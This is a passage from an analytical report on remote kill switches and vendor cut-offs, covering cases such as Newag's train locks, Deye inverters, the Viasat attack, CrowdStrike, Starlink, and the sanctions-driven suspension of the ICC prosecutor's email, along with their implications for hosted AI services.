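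Fenix had more than half a million customers, so losing one family that gave up on its solar system in anger would hardly affect the company. A robot vendor may have only a few dozen customers, each with lawyers, and a host state can freeze the vendor's local accounts or bar it from the market. Revlon, which had about 150 times Logisticon's annual sales, got its software back and filed a lawsuit in less than two weeks. For a vendor facing such opponents, the possible retaliation would matter much more than how easy the lock is to use.

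Strong customers can also try to disable the lock. Even some buyers of cheap phones replace the software to get around it, and lenders have had to work with manufacturers to stop them. A state that has seized a factory can hire engineers to work on the lock for months.

The selection effect may work badly in these markets. The Ugandan lock put off the households that valued their power most, and by the same logic a hospital, an army or a power company would be among the first to refuse a machine with a lock. But they can refuse only if they know about the lock, and some locks are hidden, like those that security researchers reported finding in Polish trains. A factory owner is also much less able to judge whether the vendor's home state will impose sanctions than a household was to judge its own chances of missing a payment.

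A family whose system has been locked for a week gets its light back as soon as it pays, but a factory locked for a week has lost that week's output and may have lost customers too. An industrial lock that followed the Indian rules, with notice and a gradual reduction, would do less of this damage, but it would also give a month's warning to a state that meant to keep the factory.

The provider of a hosted AI model needs no special device to lock out a customer, because it can suspend an account for an unpaid bill and restore it within minutes of payment. Fenix does something very similar, and the evidence from Uganda gives good reason to expect that such suspensions make customers pay. That evidence is of little help in predicting what happens when a government orders the suspension, because the customer then has no overdue payment to make and the provider may have no right to restore service.

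## Inspections and failures of remote-disable systems

Fenix told its customers about the lock before they borrowed, but buyers of trains, buses and solar equipment have sometimes learned of a maker's access only when a machine stopped or someone took it apart. An inspection can show who is able to switch a machine off, though it rarely shows whether anyone intends to or would have the legal right.

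### Ways to stop a machine from afar

A connected machine usually has a computer that runs its motors and a modem that links it to the maker's servers. When the maker sends an update over that link, the machine downloads the file, checks the maker's digital signature and installs it. The signature proves that the file came from the maker and has not been altered, but a faulty or hostile update from the maker passes the same check as a repair.

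The maker can also refuse a machine permission to run. Some machines periodically check with a server that their licence is still valid, and some researchers want to build a similar check into AI chips. Other machines do part of their work on the vendor's computers and stop, or do less, when they can't connect to them. Locking code hidden in a machine needs no connection, because a date, a place or some other trigger activates it. A vendor can also stop sending parts and technicians.

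| Route | How soon it takes effect | What the party holding the machine can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed update | Minutes to days, once the machine is online | Hold updates back, test them on a few machines, keep a way to reinstall the old version |
| Revoked account or licence | Seconds for a hosted service; at the next check for a machine | Agree on offline use in the contract; have a second supplier ready |
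| Lost cloud service | At once, or when stored instructions run out | Keep a local controller that works without the link |
| Hidden locking code | When its trigger occurs, perhaps years after the sale | Have outsiders inspect the software, or pay the vendor to unlock it |
| Withheld maintenance | Weeks to years | Stock parts, train mechanics, buy second-hand |

Unplugging the modem defends against the first two routes only if the machine keeps running without a connection. In late 2024, some solar inverters made by the Chinese firm Deye stopped working in the United States. (An inverter turns the current from solar panels into the kind the grid uses.) Deye said in heise online's *Photovoltaics* that nobody had switched them off remotely, and that they had failed a regular check that each inverter runs on its own authorisation. Deye's contracts forbid distributors to sell models that lack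 American safety certification in the United States.

According to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, inverters with no internet connection kept working. A Deye inverter therefore stopped when it received a refusal from the server, but not when it couldn't reach the server. An expiring authorisation would have stopped it in both cases.

Deye said the shutdown affected "a few inverters", all in the United States, while BornCity also reported cases in Britain and Pakistan. Deye's mechanism disabled equipment that households had paid for. The company cited its contracts with distributors, but the households had never signed those contracts, so they look like weak legal authority for disabling the households' property.

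Owners may also find it hard to cut the link completely. heise online's *Balcony power plants* reports that on another occasion Deye sent an update that reached inverters even where owners had blocked a particular internet address in their firewalls, and that some of the updated inverters stopped supplying electricity.

### Locking code in Polish trains

In spring 2022 the Polish workshop Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS) reassembled a train after its million-kilometre overhaul, but it would not move. The on-board computer showed that everything was ready, but no voltage reached the motors. The train was one of eleven that the manufacturer Newag had sold to the regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie. Newag had bid for the overhaul contract and lost because its price was about $750,000 higher.

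More trains failed in the same way. The operator lost its six longest trains and had to cut its timetable. According to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023), someone at SPS then searched Google for "Polish hackers" and found Dragon Sector, a group known for winning security competitions. Three of its members took the job.

They copied the memory of computers from working and stalled trains and found that a few stored values differed. Resetting those values started the first train at 8:42 a.m. The operator's managers were due at 9:30 that morning, ready to cancel the contract, but they let SPS continue.

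Dragon Sector needed months more to work out what had set those values. Some of the code contained the map coordinates of workshops that could service the trains, and it locked any train that spent at least ten days at one of them. Newag's own workshop was also on the list, under a separate condition that the group believed was for testing. Other code locked a train after someone replaced a certain component, or made it break down after a million kilometres. The group examined the software of 29 trains and found undocumented functions in 24 of them.

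One train's computer was programmed to report a broken compressor if the day was 21 or later, the month was November or later, and the year was 2021 or later. The programmer presumably wanted the fault to start on 21 November 2021, around a planned overhaul, and persist. Because the code tested the day and month separately, the fault cleared on 1 December, returned on 21 December and cleared again on 1 January. The train was in the workshop until January 2022, so it was out of service during both periods. It broke down in November 2022, when it was not being serviced.

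The location check also disabled trains by mistake. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* describes a batch of trains that switched themselves off while passing through Mińsk Mazowiecki station with passengers aboard.

These locks were triggered on board, without a command from outside. Dragon Sector said in Railway Technology that nobody can update the trains' software over the mobile network or the internet. On one train, the computer did send the lock status to a device connected to a mobile modem, so someone at a distance could perhaps have seen that the train had locked.

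Operators got around the locks in several ways. Some paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took Newag ten minutes, according to Chaos Computer Club's *We've not been trained for this*. Others used a tool that Dragon Sector wrote, and Koleje Mazowieckie disconnected the GPS receiver. The train with the date fault was left unfixed because fixing it meant changing the software itself, and the new version would have needed full certification before the train could legally run.

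### Newag's denial and the lawsuits

In its 2025 white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish rail safe?"), Newag denies ever installing anything to cause breakdowns or to stop competitors from servicing its trains. It argues that servicing brings in only about 5 per cent of its business and that breakdowns hurt the reputation it relies on to sell new trains. It blames SPS for taking on the servicing work without a licence for the control software. It also says that the Polish competition authority declined to open a case in 2022 and treated the matter as a private dispute.

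The commercial argument has some merit, but it is weaker than the percentage suggests. iFixit estimates that servicing this family of trains is worth about $40 million a year, and charging €20,000 for ten minutes' work is lucrative.

Newag has also suggested that the hackers or its competitors tampered with the software. SPS hired the hackers only after the trains had stopped, which is strong evidence that they didn't cause the failures. Two trains that were still waiting to go to SPS also locked up, so the workshop's mechanics can't have broken those. Woźniak's *Newag admits* quotes the company's lawsuit as stating that Dragon Sector installed no modified software. Poland's computer emergency team found the group's analysis trustworthy. The evidence that the locks exist is therefore about as strong as it could be without Newag's agreement. The code doesn't show who ordered it or why, although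 it's hard to think of an innocent explanation for targeting rival workshops.

The Warsaw trial opened in August 2024. Newag is claiming about 6.5 million zloty ($1.7 million) from SPS and the three hackers for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and is seeking another 5.1 million zloty in Gdańsk. EU law lets the lawful purchaser of a program decompile it to correct errors, including by disabling a function. Newag argues that Dragon Sector corrected no error because it only changed a stored value, and that neither SPS nor the operator held a licence.

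Poland's Central Anti-Corruption Bureau announced in *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units* that it would audit a different Newag contract, for 17 trains, and examine technical measures the company may have used. According to iFixit, three more trains locked up after the defendants in the lawsuits went public, and Newag at first refused to unlock them but then gave in.

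The operators owned the trains, had them in their possession, and had drivers and a 20,000-page manual, but they still couldn't run them. Copyright law made removing the lock risky even for people who knew how. That risk would deter a workshop much more than a state that had seized the trains, because the state could ignore a lawsuit.

### What Ruter found in its buses

In 2025, Ruter, which organises public transport in Oslo, tested two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. It took them into a mine to shut out external signals (Fortune, 2025). Yutong could reach its bus's control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. About 850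 Yutong buses run in Norway, EVMagz reports.

Yutong replied that remote control was "technically impossible". The company said in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not the control of the vehicle. This is hard to reconcile with a connection to the power supply. Yutong may well ask for approval every time, but that is a company policy, which could change overnight. Ruter described a way the maker could stop a bus but reported no case of Yutong doing so.

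The test is poor evidence about Chinese buses in particular. The VDL bus was safe from remote interference because it could not receive updates over the air, and it was three years older than the Chinese bus. Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests* links the risk to over-the-air updating in modern buses generally. A new European bus with the same feature might have given the same result.

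Ruter can easily isolate the Yutong bus because the bus has a single connection to the outside and its systems are only loosely integrated. Ruter is also adding a delay to incoming signals so that its engineers have time to examine an update before it reaches the bus. It expects such protections to become harder as driver assistance ties a bus's systems more closely together.

Experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and the platform's provider has since fixed them. Anyone who breaks into an update channel can gain power over the systems it updates, whatever the maker intends.

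### Radios in solar inverters

In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts who take grid equipment apart had found communication devices not listed in the product documents inside some Chinese solar inverters. They had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in some batteries. Power companies normally put a firewall between an inverter and its maker, and a hidden radio would bypass that firewall.

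The story, which The Watch reprinted, relied on two unnamed people who would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices were involved. Reuters could not find out how much equipment the experts had examined. The US Department of Energy replied that such functions "may not have malicious intent" but that buyers needed to know about them. Huawei, the largest maker of inverters, declined to comment. pv magazine (2025) said it could not verify the report. In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo". That seems fair, because without a model number or a photograph, outsiders cannot repeat the inspection the way other engineers could with the Polish trains.

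The remote access that inverter makers openly advertise is enough to cause concern. In DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026), Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council said, "All inverter companies, they do have something like a kill switch." The makers use it for safety and to steady the grid. A handful of Chinese firms supplied the inverters for more than 220 gigawatts of European solar capacity. Podewils thinks that control of roughly 10 gigawatts, less than 5 per cent of that capacity, would be enough for major disruption. Experts in the Reuters story put the figure at 3 to 4 gigawatts.

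These figures call for caution because Podewils speaks for European manufacturers, who would gain from a ban, and because solar capacity differs from solar output. Switching off every inverter on a winter night would do almost nothing. On a sunny afternoon the danger is real, because continental Europe's grid keeps enough reserves to cover a sudden loss of only about 3 gigawatts. DW reported no known case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

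Governments have acted on the possibility alone. In May 2026 the European Commission stopped the use of EU funds for Chinese inverters, but member states can still buy them with their own money, and installed ones can stay. In July the US telecommunications regulator put all foreign-made power inverters and "advanced robotic devices" on its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk (FCC 2026). New models of listed equipment can't get the approval they need unless the defence department (or, for inverters, the homeland security department) grants an exception.

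The decision warned that foreign firms could turn inverters off, and that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer the robots". The FCC defines the robots as mobile ones, such as humanoids and four-legged machines, so the rule probably wouldn't cover the arms in the car-parts factory. The rule depends on where a robot is built, regardless of the maker's nationality, so it would cover robots that an American firm built abroad. A robot built in the United States could have the same remote access and stay off the list.

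### The switch nobody has inspected

The evidence for ASML's switch is weaker still, because it comes from unnamed people and no outside engineer has published an examination of the switch. According to the Bangkok Post, ASML told the Dutch government about the switch when officials asked what would happen in an invasion. ASML had good reason to sound reassuring, and the claim may also be useful as a deterrent even if the switch works less well than advertised.

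Withholding the technicians would be more reliable than using the switch. The switch is reportedly meant only to deny the machines to an invader. TSMC owns the machines, so without an invasion ASML would presumably need TSMC's consent or a government order to turn one off.

### The attack on Viasat's modems

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers broke into the network that manages KA-SAT, a satellite broadband service owned by the American company Viasat. They got in through a badly configured VPN, which lets staff connect from outside, and reached the part that operators use to manage customers' modems. They then sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data in the modems' memory, leaving them unable to rejoin the network.

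Most of the damage happened in about 45 minutes, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022). Several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service. Viasat found no sign that the attackers had tampered with the modems' software or its update process. They didn't need to, because they could do enough harm with the ordinary management tools.

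A factory reset could restore the modems, and Viasat restored some over the air. It judged that replacing the others would be quicker, and within five weeks it had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems to its distributors. It did not publish the cost.

The German manufacturer Enercon monitored and controlled wind turbines over the same satellite link, and it lost contact with 5,800 of them in central Europe, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. Evwind reports that the turbines kept generating in automatic mode because each can regulate itself without outside instructions. According to Modern Power Systems, Enercon restored contact by replacing modems or, at some wind farms, by switching to the mobile phone network. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption* reports that Enercon had reconnected more than 95 per cent of the turbines by 19 April, nearly eight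 weeks after the attack.

The outage affected eleven gigawatts of turbines, more than Podewils's threshold for major disruption to the grid, but it caused no such disruption because the turbines kept running without the link. The robot factory would have stopped within minutes of losing its connection, because a remote model must approve every part. A simple on-site inspection program would let the factory keep running, even if the program rejected many good parts.

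### The CrowdStrike update and later outages

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. It often sends its customers small files that describe new attack methods. On 19 July 2024 it released a file that made the software look for a twenty-first item of data when there were only twenty. The software read a part of memory it should not have, which crashed Windows. Many computers loaded the file again at every restart and crashed again.

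CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but these disproportionately belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and other large organisations. The corrected file was of little use to a computer that crashed before it could download it, so staff often had to start machines one at a time in a special mode and delete the bad file by hand. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 per cent of its affected customers' machines were back online after six days.

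The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its loss at around $500 million. CrowdStrike caused the outage by accident and had every reason to want its customers' computers to work.

A similar accident disrupted AI services on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, uses a regularly updated file to tell human visitors from bots. By Cloudflare's account, a database change doubled the size of that file. The network copied the larger file to all of its machines, and the program that reads it failed because the file exceeded a fixed size limit. Many users could not reach ChatGPT or Claude, though neither model caused the outage. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. A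 factory that depended on a hosted model behind Cloudflare could have lost access that day even though the model's provider had not cut it off.

Vehicles can also stop together because they rely on the same remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many requests arrived at once that replies were late, some cars stood waiting in the road, and the company suspended the service.

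### Many machines on one channel

Suppose a firm has 1,000 robots and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down in a given week. About ten will be out of action in a typical week, and twenty spares will be enough in all but one or two weeks in a thousand. Suppose instead that the robots never break down by themselves, but a shared update channel has a 1 per cent chance each week of stopping them all. The average is still ten robots a week, but the firm loses none in 99 weeks out of 100 and all 1,000 in the other, when any spares running the same software would stop too.

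Repairs also take longer when many machines fail at once. A technician who can fix one robot in an hour can't fix 1,000 before the firm loses its customers, and every other firm with the same robots needs the same technicians. Viasat had to find tens of thousands of replacement modems at once because so many had failed together.

Sending updates slowly is also dangerous, because once attackers know of a flaw, they can exploit any machine that hasn't received the fix. A machine that can't be updated over the air stays vulnerable until a mechanic can repair it. The outage caused by the attack on Viasat could have lasted longer if the company had been unable to restore any modems remotely.

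The usual compromise is to send an update to a few machines first. Call the chance that an update is faulty *p*, and the chance that attackers will strike during one day of waiting *q*. Suppose, for simplicity, that a bad update and an attack do equal damage and that a day is long enough for a fault to show. Sending the update to everyone at once puts an expected share *p* of the machines out of action. Sending it to 1 per cent and waiting a day costs about 0.01*p* + *q*. Waiting is therefore better whenever:

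*q* < 0.99 × *p*

If one update in 1,000 is faulty, waiting a day is worthwhile when the chance of an attack that day is below about one in 1,000, as it is for most routine updates. If attackers are already using the flaw and have a 5 per cent chance of striking on any day, the firm should send the repair to everyone immediately. Security companies are often close to this second situation, which is why CrowdStrike sent its files out so fast. Even so, releasing the update first to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers would have crashed only 85,000 of them. CrowdStrike has since moved to staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive updates.

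Dividing a network into separate parts also limits the damage. The attack on Viasat stayed within one section of KA-SAT, and government customers on the same satellite kept their service.

A vendor's staged release protects customers from the vendor's mistakes, but not from a vendor that wants to stop every machine, or is ordered to by its home state, because the vendor can skip the stages. To guard against that, the customer has to control how long updates are delayed, as Ruter plans to do with its buses. Even then, any test that ended before the trigger date would miss a date trigger like the one in the Polish train, which would later stop every machine on the same day. Finding it in advance would require reading the code as closely as Dragon Sector did, which took months, and few buyers could do that for every update.

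## Cases in which vendors cut off customers

The few cases in which vendors cut off customers are the best evidence of whether a vendor would do so. An engineer who takes a bus apart can learn only that its maker could stop it.

| Case | Who decided | Law or pressure | How fast | What stopped | What the target did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm machines from Melitopol, 2022 | The dealer or John Deere | None | By the time they reached Chechnya | The machines | Looked for someone to break the lock | No reported recovery |
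| Starlink in Ukraine, 2022–23 | SpaceX | Mostly none | At once | Connections in some areas, and for drones | Kept using the service | A Pentagon contract |
| Court prosecutor's email, 2025 | Disputed | US sanctions | Within about three months | One man's account | Changed provider | US sanctions on the whole court |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Microsoft | EU sanctions | Within days | Email and office software | Sued in Delhi | Service restored days later |

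### Stolen machines from Melitopol

Russian troops who occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in 2022 took 27 farm machines from a John Deere dealer. CNN reported the theft that May and valued the machines at nearly $5 million. Some of them travelled more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya, and the dealer could track them by GPS. When the new holders tried to start the combine harvesters, they found that the machines had been locked remotely. CNN's source was an unnamed local businessman, and it is unclear whether the dealer or Deere locked them.

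This was a very easy decision for Deere. The dealer wanted the machines stopped, and the thieves were unlikely ever to become paying customers, so Deere had little reason to make a deal with them. A robot vendor, by contrast, might be tempted to serve whoever had seized a factory. The lock didn't bring the machines back, though. The soldiers probably didn't know about it, in which case it can't have deterred the theft either.

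The lock left the harvesters worth only their parts, at least for a while. According to CNN's source, the people holding them had found consultants in Russia who were trying to get around the lock. They may well have succeeded. Vice had reported in 2017 that American farmers were using cracked Deere software from Ukraine, and in August 2022 the security researcher Sick Codes showed at a conference in Las Vegas that he could take over a Deere tractor's console.

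### SpaceX's limits on Starlink

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, runs the Starlink satellite internet service, which Ukraine's army came to depend on within weeks of Russia's invasion. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in occupied Crimea, and the drones lost their connection. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his biography of Musk that Musk had ordered the coverage turned off. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that coverage near Crimea had never been on and that Musk had refused an urgent request to switch it on.

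Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later said that sanctions barred service to Crimea without US government approval, so the decision may not have been entirely his. Refusing to activate a service can do as much damage as cutting it off, and a customer will find it much harder to call the refusal a breach of contract.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage shut off around Kherson during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in autumn 2022. At least a hundred terminals reportedly went offline and troops lost contact with their drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. It did acknowledge a later restriction when its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones.

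Ukraine had no comparable service to move to, so it kept using Starlink. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX to supply Starlink to Ukraine. As a paying customer, the Pentagon had far more leverage than Ukraine had alone. In February 2026 SpaceX acted on Ukraine's behalf by cutting off terminals that Ukraine had not registered, including many in Russian hands.

### The prosecutor's email

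In February 2025, President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), by executive order after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The order barred American companies from supplying Khan with technology, and violations can bring twenty years in prison, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. Khan lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service, as the Associated Press first reported in May.

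In a statement that month, Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the ICC throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, and had at no point stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both claims can be true, because the court was the customer and Khan was one of its users.

Hugh Milward, a senior legal director at Microsoft, went further and told a House of Commons committee that the ICC, "not Microsoft", had decided to turn off Khan's email (Briefly, *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*). Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct the record and apologised for an "inaccuracy" (Ground News, *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*). *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) notes that the correction followed reports that Microsoft had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose its service entirely. If those reports are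 right, the court did disconnect Khan, but only because Microsoft had threatened to cut off the whole court.

The court then began reducing its dependence. In October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package developed by a company that the German interior ministry founded. By September 2026 it had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). It had also found emergency solutions for banking and health insurance, and had paid its staff months in advance. Office software was probably easier to replace than the systems that prosecutors use for evidence. They review evidence with cloud software from Relativity, a Chicago company that signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with the court in 2022, and the evidence is stored in another American firm's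 system.

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. American companies have six months to end their business with it, according to *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026). But the US Treasury issued a licence the same day for certain dealings in telecommunications and enterprise software. The blog post *October 9, 2026* (Mr. Sanctions, 2026) reproduces the licence. It has no end date, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (Sputnik, 2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a report in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant.

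Washington has for now spared the service that many had feared the court would lose. It might have wanted to protect American companies' sales, or seen less to gain once the court had begun to leave the service. Payments are the more urgent problem. The Dutch foreign minister has until spring to find a way to keep the court's payments flowing, a task he called "challenging" in The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026).

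### Nayara Energy

In July 2025 the EU froze the assets of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49.13 per cent owned by the Russian state firm Rosneft. Microsoft responded within days by suspending Nayara's email, Teams accounts and other office software. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services shortly before a scheduled hearing, so the dispute ended without a ruling on whether EU sanctions could justify a cut-off in India.

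*When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) found no public evidence that the EU had ordered Microsoft to stop or restore the service. The sanctions bar European firms, including European subsidiaries of foreign firms, from providing a listed company with "economic resources". Under European Commission guidance, services can count as such resources. Microsoft has staff and infrastructure in Europe, and Christakis thinks it probably suspended the whole service, then worked out what it could lawfully provide.

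Nayara reportedly cut production at its refinery that month, but shippers and insurers were also abandoning the company, so losing the software may have contributed little to the cut. Unlike the ICC, Nayara could sue Microsoft in a country where Microsoft has a large business and whose government said it did not recognise such sanctions.

Foreign sanctions have also harmed a company in the EU. Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank with a Russian parent, was still solvent when it went bankrupt in April 2022. The EU had not sanctioned it directly, but after the US and Britain sanctioned its parent, other banks blocked its accounts and many of its digital suppliers said they could no longer support it. European officials who object to the American power to cut off customers can cite this case, as Indian officials can cite Nayara.

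### Vendors acting alone and vendors obeying a state

Few vendors have cut off a paying customer without some pressure from a state. Microsoft did so in September 2025, after press reports that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. It reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and disabled some of the storage and AI services that a unit of Israel's defence ministry used. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere.

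When a vendor cuts off a customer by its own choice, the customer can try to change its mind by arguing, offering money or complaining to the press, but a vendor obeying a state has much less freedom to restore service. In 2019 Adobe announced that it would shut off its software across Venezuela to comply with a US executive order. It restored service within weeks, but only after the US government gave it a licence. A customer cut off by state order has to bargain with the government, which, unlike the vendor, loses no revenue from the cut-off.

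There is a large group of cases in between, where a state gives no order and the vendor leaves anyway. ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the ICC for fear of American sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). That was in September 2026, before Washington had sanctioned the court as a whole. Lawyers call this overcompliance. A cautious vendor leaves if:

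chance of punishment × cost of punishment > profit from the customer

Suppose a small cloud company makes a profit of €100,000 a year from serving the court, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance each year that Washington will punish it, which would cost it €20 million. The expected annual loss is €200,000, twice the profit, so the company drops the court as a customer even though it is 99 per cent sure that it would not be punished that year. A government can therefore get a customer cut off with a vague rule and a heavy penalty, and can reverse the effect with a licence that brings the chance of punishment close to zero.

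The EU could use its blocking statute, which the Dutch foreign minister has called the "nuclear option", to forbid European companies to comply with the American sanctions. In the example, a European fine for leaving would keep the company from doing so if it raised the expected cost of leaving by more than €100,000. That might save the court's service, but it would expose the company to punishment from both sides.

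### Threats that stay private

These cases are a poor sample of vendors' threats and cut-offs because they include only those that became public. A customer that gives in to a private threat keeps its service and has good reason not to disclose the threat. If vendors made a hundred threats and ninety customers complied, newspapers might report only the other ten, and readers would conclude that threats usually fail.

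The reported warning to the ICC is a threat of this kind, and it seems to have worked. The public learned of it only because journalists kept asking and a Microsoft executive gave Parliament an inaccurate answer. Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025) reports that the British government had earlier declined to comment because Microsoft had denied blocking the account. The court says very little about its suppliers, and Microsoft says it never discusses individual customers.

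In February 2025 Reuters cited unnamed sources who said that, during talks over Ukraine's minerals, American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting the country off from Starlink. Musk denied it. Ukraine kept its service, but that does not show whether the threat was made, because Ukraine would also have kept its service if a threat had worked.

Merely proposing a cut-off can also be enough to close a business. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed cutting the Swiss bank MBaer off from the American financial system. The next day the bank dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure, so the case would not appear in a list of completed cut-offs. But the bank was already in serious trouble in Switzerland, and the proposal may only have hastened its closure.

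Case reports are good evidence of what a vendor can do and how quickly, and fairly good evidence of how customers respond. They are nearly useless for estimating how often threats succeed. Vendors that refuse a government's request are also hard to count, especially when the request comes with a secrecy order. Christakis considers sanctions-driven suspensions of core digital services rare, which is probably true of suspensions that become public.

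### Cutting off a customer and reaching its data

Pablo Chavez, who used to run public policy for Google's cloud business, thinks we should distinguish two powers that European arguments about American technology often treat as one. He calls them the kill switch and the long arm. With the kill switch, the US government uses sanctions or export controls to make a provider withdraw a service. His examples include Khan's email and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. With the long arm, the government makes a provider hand over data that the provider holds abroad, or help with surveillance.

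The powers rest on different laws. Sanctions mostly come under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and export controls under the Export Control Reform Act. The CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that a provider controls in any country, and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act covers providers' secret help with monitoring foreigners abroad. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but collection under existing approvals continues into 2027.

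The defences also differ. If a customer encrypts its files and keeps the key, a provider that receives a demand can hand over only scrambled data, but the encryption does not keep a service running. Encryption also works best on data in storage or in transit. In the robot factory, the hosted model must read each inspection image to judge the part, which exposes the image unless the provider uses hardware that keeps data sealed during processing. Chavez says this hardware is not yet a complete answer.

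A customer notices a cut-off at once but may never learn that someone has read its data. Microsoft disclosed in its report for the second half of 2025 that it had given a European business customer's content to the US government. Obtaining data can't stop a factory, but it could strengthen a threat to stop one, since a government that had read the factory's stock records would know how many weeks the factory could hold out.

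### Sovereign clouds

Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than 72 per cent of Europe's cloud market, and after the Khan affair each had to persuade European customers that their service would continue. All three offer a "sovereign cloud" as reassurance. Amazon's is run by EU residents and designed to keep working if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. Microsoft promises to challenge in court any order to suspend its European operations, and keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it had to suspend them. Google sells several versions, including one with no outside connection.

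*Deconstructing and achieving digital sovereignty for Europe* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, argues that customers should ask what controls they have instead of which country a product comes from. It recommends saving the strictest protection for the most sensitive data, because each added layer costs more and may remove features. It also warns that a fully European system would lose the economies of scale and constant security monitoring that the large American companies offer.

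Chavez points out that a contract can't override a sanctions order, so Microsoft's promise to sue protects customers only if the suit succeeds. The disconnected versions offer more protection, because a customer running one would keep its service after an order but receive no updates, giving it months rather than hours to find a replacement. The Swiss copy of the code might extend that time if the partners have enough engineers who understand it.

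### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

In June 2026 the European Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, presented a package of laws meant to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. One of them, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance, ranging from the lowest, which requires infrastructure in the EU, to the highest, which requires control over the full supply chain, free of interference from countries outside the EU. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work, and some would have to replace a foreign supplier.

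The Commission reasons that a provider subject to American law must obey American orders whatever its contracts say. Europe can't change those laws, but it can decide without Washington's agreement who may supply its governments. The middle levels could exclude American providers for this reason, although the Commission would have some room to certify providers from outside Europe.

Chavez thinks a change of owner would achieve little. A European-owned service may still run on American chips, models and software, and may need American updates and support, all of which Washington can cut off. American authorities can also demand any data an American supplier can reach. He expects Europe to spend years and billions of euros for an uncertain return. His case is strengthened by ProcoliX, which left even though it was a Dutch company in the ICC's host country.

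He is less convincing about timing. Like a factory that holds its own copy of the model, a European-owned service that has already installed its chips and software could normally keep running after an American export ban. The ICC has gained similar protection by moving to openDesk, which is open source. Ownership rules work poorly against a sanction that frightens every supplier at once, but much better against an order addressed to one American company.

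Chavez would rather have the United States limit its own power to cut off allies. It would do so only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions or stealing model weights. It would normally give the ally notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and would keep essential services running even during a full cut-off. He admits that a president can revoke such promises overnight unless Congress writes them into law.

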